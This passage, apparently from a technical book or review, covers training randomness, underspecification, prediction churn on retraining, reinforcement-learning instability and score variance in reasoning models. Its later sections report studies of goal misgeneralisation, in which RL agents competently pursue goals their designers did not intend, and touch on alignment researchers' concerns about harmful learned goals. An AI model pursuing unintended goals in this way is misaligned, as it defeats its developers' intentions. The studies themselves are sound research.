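Engineers who want a run to repeat exactly have to fix all the seeds and force the hardware to add numbers in a fixed order. In Summers and Dinneen's tests, the deterministic mode of cuDNN made training about 15 per cent slower. *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, by Zhuang and colleagues, reports much higher overheads of up to 746, 241 and 196 per cent on different GPU designs. Fort and colleagues, however, always got identical networks from identical seeds on a TPU, a Google chip for machine learning.

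Zhuang and colleagues found that this kind of randomness had no noticeable effect on overall accuracy but a much larger effect on performance on some parts of the data. They conclude that deterministic tools are critical for AI safety. Repeatability helps investigators rebuild a model that failed, and helps engineers tell whether a change in the code caused a change in behaviour.

However, fixing the seed doesn't make the model better. Suppose that one run in five produces a skin-lesion model that classifies lesions by size instead of outline. If the hospital's engineers fix the seed, they will get the same model every time, but there is still a one-in-five chance that it is the wrong one. This consistency also hides the problem by making the pipeline look stable. PLINK's choice of genetic variants was repeatable but arbitrary in the same way.

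Even with a fixed seed, the result depends on incidental details of the data and computation. Jordan found that changing only the first batch of data, or the numerical precision of the first training step, had much the same effect as his nudge. An engineer who removes one mislabelled photograph and retrains with the same seed should therefore expect the new model to differ from the old one about as much as if the seed had changed.

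Hardware can also distort the analysis of a finished model. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning changes a language model's internal activity. In an earlier version of the study, the effect of one training method seemed to grow with the number of training steps. It exceeded the variation between repeated runs in none of four models after 12 steps, two after 29 and all four after 60. But the team had analysed some of the models on a different type of GPU. When they redid the analysis on a single type, the effect exceeded that variation in three models after 12 steps, one after 29 and three after 60, and they withdrew the claim that it grew with training.

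### Different solutions or variants of one?

Two runs that disagree on many inputs may still have learned the same rule and differ only on borderline cases. Fort and colleagues found that the weights of independently trained networks are nearly at right angles to each other, about as unrelated as random lists of numbers. This does not show that the networks learned different rules, because very different weights can produce identical behaviour. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes a network's list of weights but none of its predictions.

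Predictions are better evidence of whether runs differ. Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. On a measure of how much predicted probabilities differ, networks from independent runs scored 0.384, while networks saved at different points in the same run scored 0.153. So independent runs differ by more than the fluctuations within a run. This doesn't show that they use different rules, since no class is correct for a house number.

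The clearest evidence comes from McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT copies, some of which relied on word overlap much more than others. Juneja and colleagues (2022) looked at where these copies lie in the loss landscape, which gives the training loss for every possible setting of the weights. Two models are in the same basin if the loss stays low along the straight line between them. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) reports that grouping the copies by basin gave essentially the same division as grouping them by their scores on the word-overlap sentences. The copies that made some use of grammar were in a different basin from those that mostly compared words.

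Brown and colleagues then asked where in the network the two groups diverge. They took the ten best and ten worst copies on the word-overlap sentences and joined the lower layers of one copy to the upper layers of another, a technique called stitching. The combined model should still work if the lower layers of both copies produce similar internal representations of a sentence. Joins in the first three quarters of the network caused almost no loss of accuracy. With later joins, combining copies from the same group still worked, but combining copies from different groups significantly reduced accuracy.

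These tests used only ordinary MNLI sentence pairs, on which all the copies score about the same. A team could therefore use stitching to find out whether its models fall into groups without first building a stress test, although it would still need one to learn which group is better. Brown and colleagues did not try this. They compared the two extremes, knowing in advance which copies belonged to each. The similarity of the lower layers is less surprising given that all 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights.

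Chen and colleagues looked instead for changes that every run has in common. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 900 examples of calling software functions, once with each of four seeds. To compare the models, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. They recorded which features in an earlier layer were active together with which features in a later one, and kept the 10,000 strongest links.

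Any two of the four fine-tuning runs differed in 3.4 to 3.8 per cent of their links, and each run differed from the original model in 5.7 to 6.2 per cent. The change from the original model to any single fine-tuned model was therefore less than twice as large as the difference between two runs of the same training. It still exceeded the variation between runs every time, and also did so in Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model.

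Four runs can't provide much statistical certainty, however large the effect. If fine-tuning changed nothing beyond ordinary variation between runs, the original would be like a fifth run, and each of the five would be equally likely to be the odd one out, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/5. Comparing training methods gives a stronger result. Chen and colleagues also trained four models with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. After 29 steps, all four had moved less from the original than any of the models trained on example answers. If the two methods had the same effect, the probability of the groups separating completely, in either direction, would be at most 2 × 4! × 4! / 8!, or about 3 per cent.

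Chen and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of light reinforcement learning from the variation between runs, although the model they tested had improved at its task. They treat this as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that there was none. The altered links do not establish that the model works differently either. When the researchers intervened on the features involved, two of three tests showed the reverse of the result they had expected from fine-tuning, and the third failed a quality check. Sparse autoencoders, the tool they used, are also sensitive to chance, and the researchers cite a finding that those trained on identical data share only about 30 per cent of their features.

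### Do early accidents decide the outcome?

Researchers who study AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, call this the question of path dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger described the two possibilities in 2022. If path dependence is high, small differences in training can lead to models that generalise differently. Developers could then hope to steer a model by intervening early, but one well-behaved run would be weak evidence about the next. If path dependence is low, similar training procedures produce essentially the same solution regardless of what happens during training. Findings from a careful study of one model would then apply to others, but developers could not expect retraining with a new seed to remove a harmful goal.

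The BERT copies are evidence of high path dependence, since a different data order and final layer were enough to put them in different basins. Yang and Park's small transformers are also evidence of it, since their accuracy on a stress test depended heavily on the pretraining seed. There is also some evidence that the early part of training is decisive. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes an earlier finding that runs that split after a certain point early in training stay in the same basin, even with different data orders and augmentations. Jordan found that the earlier he nudged a network, the more its final predictions changed.

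However, Jordan's fully trained networks had almost the same true accuracy on ordinary images, and nearly all the Pythia models developed their abilities at similar points in training. The one-bit experiment shows that two runs diverge quickly, but not that they learn different rules, because a process can be extremely sensitive to its starting point and still have only one kind of outcome. The experiment also suggests that the beginning of training is not uniquely important. When Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes and let them vary only afterwards, their final accuracies varied nearly as much as if they had differed from the start.

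The evidence for low path dependence is also limited, because much of it comes from ordinary test data. Even Jordan's ImageNet networks differed measurably on sketches. Alignment researchers worry most about behaviour in situations that training does not cover, and similar accuracy on familiar inputs is weak evidence that networks will behave alike in those situations.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) links inconsistent generalisation between runs to the training data and to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to favour simple rules. If this is right, path dependence may not be a general property of neural networks, and the same architecture and optimiser could give consistent results on one dataset but not on another. This would fit the BERT copies, whose training data did little to favour grammar over word overlap.

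The debate is mostly about large language models. The most informative experiment on them would be to repeat pretraining many times and test how each model generalises. Repeating only the fine-tuning takes much less compute, but the runs then all share the same pretraining, whose influence is in dispute.

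## What happens when a deployed model is retrained?

Companies retrain deployed models to use newer data or a better architecture. Each retraining also changes predictions that nobody meant to change. Churn is the disagreement rate between a deployed model and its replacement. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines it for models trained in succession on modified data, such as data with examples or features added or dropped.

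Let e₁ and e₂ be the two models' error rates and b the share of inputs that both get wrong. With two classes, the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so

churn = (e₁ − b) + (e₂ − b) = e₁ + e₂ − 2b.

Churn is at least |e₁ − e₂|, because b can't exceed the smaller error rate, and at most e₁ + e₂, because b can't be negative. The same limits hold with more classes, because whenever two models disagree, at least one is wrong.

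Two models that are each 95 per cent accurate can therefore have a churn of 0 to 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, the new model corrects every old mistake and makes as many new ones. Of 10,000 patients, 500 whom the old model diagnosed correctly would get a wrong diagnosis from the new one.

When a retrained model replaces an old one, predictions that change from right to wrong are called harmful flips, and those that change from wrong to right are called corrections. The gain in accuracy is the share of corrections minus the share of harmful flips. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) replaced a ResNet-18 with a larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and the error rate fell from 30.2 to 25.9 per cent. Harmful flips affected 4.9 per cent of the photographs, so the new model must have corrected just over 9 per cent.

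### Who is affected by churn

Users notice new mistakes on familiar inputs. Shamir and Lin (2022), in *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations*, describe someone who sees two attractive job advertisements, opens one, and later repeats the search to find the other. The system now returns a different list without that job. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, warn that such changes erode trust and make people and AI systems work together less effectively.

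Other software may also depend on a model's predictions. In online advertising, predicted click rates help determine which advertisements win an auction. The results for the winning advertisements then become training data, so small differences between two models can grow.

Churn makes it harder for engineers to tell whether a new version is better. In *Launch and Iterate*, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016) consider two models with 90 and 91 per cent accuracy, between which churn can range from 1 to 19 per cent. Engineers can compare the models by labelling only the inputs on which they disagree. If churn is 1 per cent, the new model is right on every disagreement, and ten labels are enough. If churn is 19 per cent, the new model is right on only 10 of every 19 disagreements, and the engineers need almost 1,000 labels. Even with that many, the chance of a statistically significant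 result is only about 50 per cent, because the new model must be right on 527 of 1,000 disagreements and the expected number is 526. For small gains, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to (churn / gain)², so halving the churn cuts it to about a quarter.

An apparent improvement can also disappear before launch. Shamir and Lin explain that an experimental model may do well in a live test but badly after engineers retrain it for production.

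### How churn relates to underspecification

Retraining with an underspecified pipeline can return a different member of the near-optimal set, causing churn even without distribution shift. Yan and colleagues report that two ResNet-152 networks with different starting weights both reached 78.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet but gave different predictions for 10.4 per cent of the photographs. In language tasks such as parsing, *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports harmful flips on at least 1.55 per cent of test cases when the only change was a slight one to the training configuration, such as a new seed.

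New data can also cause churn, even in a pipeline whose result does not depend on the seed. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of training photographs per class, the error rate fell by 4.9 percentage points, but the new model misclassified 4.0 per cent of the test photographs after the old model had classified them correctly. Some churn is desirable when a model is retrained on new data, because it can't improve without changing some of its predictions.

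Low churn on ordinary data does not show that two models are interchangeable. If the skin-lesion model that uses size replaced the one that uses outline, churn would be only 0.1 per cent at the first hospital but 20 per cent at the second clinic.

Engineers can estimate in advance which predictions are likely to change. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) recommends training one extra model on a random resample of the training data and flagging the inputs where the two models disagree. On eight chemistry datasets, this method was better than a single model's uncertainty at identifying predictions that would flip on retraining.

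### Training towards the old model

Cormier and colleagues change the training labels so that the new model stays close to the old one. For labels y of 1 or −1 and an old model with output f(x), the new target is

αf(x) + (1 − α)y if the old model was right, and εy if it was wrong.

They set α and ε to 0.5. Suppose a photograph of a melanoma is labelled 1. If the old model's output was 0.6, the target becomes 0.8. If it was −0.6, the target becomes 0.5, which is still on the correct side but further from the label. The method therefore never trains the new model to repeat a mistake, though it may correct mistakes more slowly.

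In nine comparisons across three datasets and three learning algorithms, the method reduced churn by 14 to 46 per cent, with little change in accuracy. In one comparison, the chance that labelling 100 disagreements would confirm the improvement rose from 42 to 87 per cent. However, that chance fell in three of the nine comparisons because the method also removed some of the corrections.

Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, use the old model's probabilities for every training example, whether it was right or wrong. This is distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The target is

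λ × (true label) + (1 − λ) × (old model's probabilities).

They prove that the best classifier under a limit on churn has the same form, a weighted average of the true class probabilities and the old model's predictions. Churn here is a smooth measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ.

Distillation can pass the old model's confident mistakes on to the new one. If the old model gave a melanoma only a 5 per cent probability and the weight on the true label, λ, is 0.3, the new target is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 33.5 per cent, which still favours the wrong diagnosis. A reason to keep the old model's probabilities even when it was wrong is that they may reflect real uncertainty about the label. In tests on two datasets, replacing these probabilities with the true labels made the results steadily worse.

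The team trained each old model on 1,000 examples and its replacement on 2,000. They compared the lowest churn each method could reach without losing accuracy relative to ordinary retraining. On CIFAR-10, this was 52.0 per cent for ordinary retraining, 45.8 per cent for a version of Cormier and colleagues' method and 29.1 per cent for distillation. Models trained on so little data are unusually unstable, so these figures are not typical of a mature product. Distillation adds no computation when the new model runs, but engineers have to train several versions to choose λ.

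### Penalising new mistakes

Yan and colleagues designed focal distillation to reduce harmful flips specifically. It penalises differences between the old and new models' outputs, with a weight of 6 where the old model was right and 1 where it was wrong. The new model is therefore still trained to match the old model's mistakes, but much less strongly. The table shows results for two ResNet-18 models trained on the same ImageNet data. The corrections are calculated from the error rates and the harmful flips.

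| Method | New model's error rate (%) | Harmful flips (% of photographs) | Corrections (% of photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.29 | 6.44 | 6.39 |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.12 | 3.90 | 3.02 |
| Focal distillation | 30.47 | 2.35 | 2.12 |
| Ensembles of 16 networks, old and new | 25.98 | 1.70 | 1.79 |

Focal distillation removed nearly two thirds of the harmful flips and about two thirds of the corrections, and it slightly raised the error rate. When accuracy stays the same, the numbers of corrections and harmful flips must be equal, so reducing one also reduces the other.

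Focal distillation reduces the accuracy gain more when the new model has much more to learn. In the experiment with twice as many photographs, it cut harmful flips from 4.0 to 2.9 per cent, but it also cut corrections from 8.9 to 6.5 per cent, so the gain in accuracy shrank from 4.9 to 3.7 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a new mistake is than an old one.

The method was also less effective when an update added new classes. When the number of classes doubled from 500 to 1,000, it reduced harmful flips on the original classes only from 8.1 to 7.1 per cent at best. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) offers the explanation that new classes crowd the original ones together, so a small shift in the boundary between two classes can overturn even a confident prediction. It proposes training that preserves the margins between the original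 classes.

All these methods tie the new model to whichever near-optimal model the company happened to deploy first. If that model classifies skin lesions by size, training the replacement to match it makes the replacement more likely to use size too. An engineer who checks only accuracy and churn would consider the update successful.

### Making every retraining more alike

Other methods make retraining more consistent without using the old model. If the old and new models are both ensembles, meaning averages of many networks, much of the chance variation cancels out. Ensembles had the lowest rate of harmful flips in the table, but each had 187 million weights, compared with 12 million for a single network.

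A company can avoid most of the cost of running an ensemble by training one network to imitate it. *ELODI* (2022) does this, and adds a penalty for differences from the old model if that model was not trained in the same way. In codistillation, several networks train together and learn from one another's predictions, and the company deploys only one. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) reports that codistillation reduced the average difference between two retrainings by 35 per cent on a public advertising dataset, about as much as an ensemble of two networks did.

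These methods have no penalty tied to the old model, so they don't train the new model to repeat the old one's mistakes or keep its correct answers. A mistake that most of the networks share will probably remain, and the new model may lose a correct answer that the old one got by chance.

The best evidence from a system in use comes from Google's search advertising. *On the Factory Floor* (2022) measures the relative difference between two models' predicted click rates for each advertisement and averages the results. For example, predictions of 2.0 and 2.4 per cent differ by 0.4 divided by their mean of 2.2, or 18 per cent. The average was 17 per cent for ordinary networks. Using an ensemble of three reduced it to 12 per cent, and penalising similarity between the ensemble's members reduced it to 10 per cent. Some standard methods, including dropout, data augmentation and fixing the starting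 weights, either did not help or reduced accuracy.

Google then got below 10 per cent with a single network by changing its activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. The usual function, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, which leaves a sharp corner at zero. The replacement, SmeLU, rounds off this corner. For an input z between −β and β, its output is

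(z + β)² / 4β.

Shamir and Lin argue that ReLU's corner creates a rougher loss landscape, so the order of updates has more influence on where training ends. SmeLU also improved accuracy by 0.1 per cent, around the level Google considers significant for this system. By contrast, ensembles were less accurate than single networks that used the same amount of compute, and harder to maintain.

Google made these measurements on a private system, so outsiders can't check them. They also concern ordinary predictions, not behaviour under a distribution shift. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT, which already uses a smooth activation function, still differed widely on sentences with subject and object swapped.

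### When a new language model replaces an old one

Language model updates usually change much more than the seed, and they can cause many harmful flips. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared old and new versions in five updates of open models with seven to nine billion weights. On 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, the new versions gave wrong answers to between 24.7 and 29.3 per cent of the questions that the old versions had answered correctly.

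These percentages are shares of the inputs the old model got right, so they are not comparable with those of Yan and colleagues, who divide by all inputs. In the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, 365 of 1,245 correct answers became wrong, which is 29.3 per cent of the correct answers but 12.2 per cent of all questions. Overall accuracy rose by 2.1 points.

Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. The old models got only 28 to 42 per cent of the questions right, and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the models solved step by step, four of the updates lost only 2.6 to 8.1 per cent of the correct answers. The fifth, a minor update of Mistral, lost 23.6 per cent even though its accuracy rose by 12.7 points. Sheng and Lu tested no large commercial models and switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so the rates for current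 leading systems may be quite different.

The prompt also affects how many answers change. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies language models that judge whether documents are relevant to a search. Engineers often upgrade such a system by changing only the model's name in the software, assuming the newer model will do everything at least as well. The study found harmful flips even where overall performance improved, and one of its two prompts produced far more of them than the other for nearly all model families.

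Several methods aim to make these updates more compatible. *MUSCLE* (2024) trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on top of the new base model. The adapter is meant to keep the new model's accuracy while preserving the old model's correct answers. *RAGFlip* (2026) describes earlier work that reduces harmful flips by interpolating between model weights.

A company can also keep the old model running. Adam and colleagues combine the predictions of both versions, and report less churn than existing methods with less computation than ensembles. Sheng and Lu instead sent the 10 per cent of requests most at risk of a harmful flip to the old model. They tried this on three updates, and accuracy clearly improved in only one, by 1.8 points on 164 programming problems, or about three problems. Accuracy had no net change in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third, because the old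 model got some requests wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. They also chose the warning signal for each update after seeing the results, so a company that had to choose in advance might do worse.

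## Is unstable reinforcement learning the same problem?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error instead of from labelled examples. The program, called an agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, nowadays usually a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt at the task, or episode:

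G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

Training adjusts the policy to raise the average return.

Chance differences between runs can grow more in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, where engineers collect the data before training and every run sees much the same examples. A reinforcement learning agent's policy determines which data it learns from next. Suppose a maze has a small reward at the end of the left corridor and a large one at the end of the right. An agent that happens to find the small reward first will turn left more often, learn more about the left corridor, and may never discover the large reward.

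Runs that differ only in seed can therefore end with very different training returns. This is instability, and engineers can see it during training. Underspecification means that agents with equal training returns can behave differently in new environments. A run that fails in training is not an example of it, because that run is not in the near-optimal set. If 60 per cent of runs succeed, an engineer who trains five agents and keeps the one with the highest training return will have a working agent 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). But training return cannot help the engineer choose between two agents that both earn the maximum.

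### One algorithm that looks like two

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. All ten used the same algorithm, TRPO, which limits how far one update can change the policy, and only the seed varied. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average return over the course of training. The two curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over the whole of training gave p = 0.0016.

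There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and about six of them would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. The experiment therefore shows that such a split can occur, but it doesn't measure how often. The result was still worrying, because researchers were comparing algorithms on samples this small. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that all the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

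A simple model shows how easily this can happen. Suppose that each run either succeeds, with probability 0.6 and a return of 3,000, or fails, with a return of 500. If two groups of five runs have k₁ and k₂ successes, their mean returns differ by

2,500 × (k₁ − k₂) / 5 = 500 × (k₁ − k₂).

The means differ by at least 1,000 whenever one group has at least two more successes than the other. The groups have the same number of successes with probability 0.25 and differ by one with probability 0.42, so a researcher would see a gap of 1,000 or more between two groups of runs of the same algorithm with probability 0.33. With 20 runs in each group, this would happen less than 2 per cent of the time.

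Real returns can look much like this. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran two popular algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. When the task was to swing a pendulum upright, 30 per cent of PPO runs failed, and the returns formed two separate clusters. Only about 32 per cent of all results were statistically compatible with a bell curve.

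Tanaka and Mahmood measured the spread as the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, as a share of the possible range of returns. On 21 tasks that all four algorithms could learn to some extent, the spread averaged 29 per cent for PPO, 20 per cent for SAC, and 18 and 12 per cent for two newer algorithms. In their supervised experiments, it was at most 5 per cent. Accuracy and return are different scales, so the comparison is only rough. The returns covered all of training, so slow learning lowered a run's return, but the spread was similar over the last 100,000 steps alone.

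Small differences in code can matter as much as the seed. Henderson and colleagues compared three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah, using the same network size for each. The implementations had average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205.

### Benchmarks and the interquartile mean

Researchers usually compare algorithms on a set of tasks. One such benchmark, Atari 100k, consists of 26 video games, and an agent gets only two to three hours of play on each. Scores are normalised so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Most papers reported the median score across games from three or five runs, with no estimate of its uncertainty.

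Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained each of five algorithms 100 times on every game. They then repeatedly drew small samples of these runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The medians varied enough between samples to cast doubt on published rankings. For example, the algorithm OTR had a higher published score than DER, but the larger sample suggested that DER might be better. Reliably detecting a 25 per cent improvement using medians took about 25 runs, and a 10 per cent improvement took 100.

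Few groups have enough computing power for that many runs. On the full Atari benchmark, five runs on each of more than 50 games take over 1,000 days of GPU time. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend reporting confidence intervals and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which is the average score across all runs on all tasks after discarding the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. The median depends on only one or two tasks in the middle of the ranking and would stay the same if the scores on nearly half the tasks fell to zero. The interquartile mean uses half of all the scores, so it varies less from sample to sample.

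The researcher calculates the confidence interval by resampling the runs separately for each task, much as the Multi-Bootstrap resamples seeds. These intervals were reliable with ten runs but too narrow with three. When Agarwal and colleagues applied similar methods to earlier results on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, some claims of progress looked doubtful. One algorithm had only a 40 to 50 per cent chance of beating the method it was said to improve on.

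The interquartile mean is useful for comparing algorithms but can hide failed runs. In the simple model, an algorithm that fails in one run out of five would have an interquartile mean of 3,000 over many runs, the same as an algorithm that never fails, because all its failures would be in the lowest quarter of runs, which is discarded. Confidence intervals don't show the risk either because, as Tanaka and Mahmood explain, these intervals describe uncertainty about the average. They shrink as the number of runs grows, while the spread between runs stays the same. Someone who can train only one agent needs to know how often training fails.

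### Why some runs fail

In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021), Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger looked for the cause of instability in an agent that learns to control simulated bodies from images. They trained it 40 times on each of five tasks. On a walking task, most runs did well, but several had made no progress after 500 of the 1,000 training episodes, and most of those never recovered.

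A bad start did not explain the failures. Bjorck and colleagues trained pairs of agents with the same starting weights and the same initial experience but different randomness afterwards, and the correlation between the two agents' returns was close to zero. Starting with an image-processing network that had already learned useful features also did not solve the problem. Chance in the final evaluation was not the explanation either. *Let's Play Again* (2019) had highlighted that a single trained agent can score differently each time it plays, but here that variation was small compared with the differences between runs.

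The failed runs had a numerical fault in common. The agent calculates a number z for each action and converts it to a value between −1 and 1 with the function tanh(z), whose slope is

1 − tanh²(z).

The slope is 1 at z = 0 but only 0.02 where the action is 0.99, so the signal for correcting the policy almost vanishes there. In runs that failed, the actions stayed close to −1 or 1 throughout training. All the runs seemed to start in this state, but most escaped.

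Bjorck and colleagues rescaled the last layer's input features to a fixed length, which helps keep z from growing too large. They also penalised large values of z and added a short phase of extra image learning. On the walking task, the standard deviation of the return fell from 350 to 6, while the mean rose from 769 to 964. Across all five tasks, the average standard deviation fell from 181 to 82. A version with two further changes reduced it more than threefold across 21 tasks.

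Much of this agent's instability therefore came from an avoidable engineering fault, but the same fix may not work elsewhere. Tanaka and Mahmood found that similar rescaling narrowed the spread for PPO but left it mostly unchanged for SAC. Discarding failed runs is not a full solution when an agent learns in the real world, because the agent may already have done damage during those runs.

### Equal skill, different goals

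To find underspecification, researchers have to take agents that were equally successful in training and compare them in a different environment. Testing them on new levels from the same source is not enough, because that is the equivalent of measuring held-out accuracy. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) ran this kind of test on CoinRun, a video game that generates its levels at random. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially when tested on levels they had not seen.

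In CoinRun, the coin is normally at the far right of the level. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) reports that agents that had consistently reached the coin in training ignored it completely when it was placed at random in testing. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn the same reward in training, so the training data do not determine which goal the agent learns. However, the example does not show whether another seed would have produced an agent that looks for the coin.

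In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) compared seeds by training 100 agents to reach a yellow line in small mazes. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes, which offered a choice between a line of another colour and a yellow gem. When the line was red, most agents strongly preferred the gem. When it was green, many agents went for the line and others for the gem, though nearly all still navigated well. If the researchers had tested only the red line, they could easily have concluded that the seed hardly mattered.

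The agents see each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow consists of red and green, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line through either channel, and training favours neither. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on the red channel chose the yellow gem, while those relying on the green channel chose the green line. To check this, they trained another 100 agents on a plain black background. When these had to choose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly. That choice explained 56 per cent of the variance in their preference between the yellow gem and a red line, so the channel seems to account for much of the preference but not all of it.

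This is underspecification, though Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not select agents with identical training returns. They trained each agent until they judged that it had converged, and measured skill by the number of steps the agent took to reach an object in the test mazes. Agents that always reached the goal did earn the same return, because the only reward was a fixed amount for reaching it. The seed also determined the training mazes, so part of the difference in skill may come from the data.

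Rare behaviour is harder to detect. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly skilled and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An engineer who tested 59 of these agents would have had about an 11 per cent chance of including it. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek searched many measurements for unusual agents, and such a search will nearly always find one that is unique in some way.

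Other choices in the pipeline can also determine which goal an agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training methods in games such as one where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner. All the methods earned high returns on levels where the cheese was in the corner. When it was somewhere else, some agents still went to the corner. The agents' equal returns on ordinary levels suggest underspecification. However, the training methods may systematically favour different goals, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of chance.

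Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, varied the training history of 108 agents that learned to find coloured shapes in mazes. They trained some agents on one goal and others on two goals in succession, then gave each agent 276 different pairs of objects to choose between. The choices were fairly consistent. The researchers scored each object separately for each agent, and for about 90 per cent of unseen pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

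After the second stage of training, agents still valued features of their first goal, even when those features no longer brought any reward. A model based on only the last stage predicted their choices less accurately than one based on both. Including the order of the stages improved predictions only slightly. Brown and Young used one seed for each training history, so they can't say how much two agents with the same history would differ. Their results show that behaviour that training doesn't specify need not be random, because earlier stages can determine it in a partly predictable way.

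### Reasoning in language models

Companies now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to solve problems in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explains that, as with other agents, the model learns from data it generates itself. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's reward r_i with the average r̄ for that problem:

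A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Attempts with a positive A_i become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely. If every attempt is wrong, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time and gets eight attempts has a 66 per cent chance (0.95⁸) of failing them all. Luck therefore influences which difficult problems a model begins to learn from.

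It is hard to measure how much the training seed matters because a finished model's score also varies. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem once and fail the next time. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each without retraining them, and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. One of its tests, the AIME 2024 math competition, has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation of a score on 30 questions can't exceed 9.1 points, so the highest figures may be gaps between the best and worst results.

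Averaging repeated attempts reduces this noise but does not remove it. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gave a small Qwen3 model eight attempts at every question and repeated the test with three sampling seeds. The model's average score on one competition ranged from 20.4 to 27.1 per cent, while its average over four competitions ranged only from 34.0 to 35.3 per cent. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five repeated tests can lead to different conclusions.

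If τ is the standard deviation between trained models, ν the standard deviation between tests of one model, and m the number of tests per model, the measured scores have a variance of

τ² + ν²/m.

Suppose τ is 2 points and ν is 6. With one test per model, the scores have a standard deviation of 6.3 points, nearly all of it from sampling noise. With 16 tests per model, the standard deviation falls to 2.5 points, most of it from real differences between the models.

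There is little evidence on training seeds themselves. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained models to answer questions using a search tool, with three kinds of reward and three seeds for each. Rewarding only exact matches with the correct answer gave the worst result at every seed, even when models were scored on their share of exact matches. If the three rewards were equally good, one of them would still come last at all three seeds by chance one time in nine. The result suggests, but does not prove, that the choice of reward mattered more than the seed.

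*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) had AI coding agents train a small language model further and repeated the training with three seeds. Most standard deviations were between one and three points, but the largest were 5.6 for mathematics and 6.9 for programming. In the mathematics case, the average score was 6.7 points below the original model's, but with only three runs a drop of that size could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.18). The study does not isolate reinforcement learning, and its figures also include some sampling noise. The seed can matter in supervised fine-tuning too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing the seed affected the results more than any tested change to the data or training recipe.

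These differences are all in test scores, so instability alone could explain them. To find underspecification, researchers would have to repeat something like the maze experiment with language models that have equal training rewards. The simplified maze needed about 40 minutes of GPU time per agent, which made hundreds of repetitions practical. Published comparisons of this kind for large language models are hard to find.

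## Do ensembles protect against it?

An engineer who has trained several equally accurate models can use them together instead of choosing one. In a deep ensemble, the engineer trains several networks separately from different random seeds and averages their predicted probabilities. The average may be a better prediction than a single network's, and disagreement between the networks may signal that a person should check the input.

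### How averaging reduces errors

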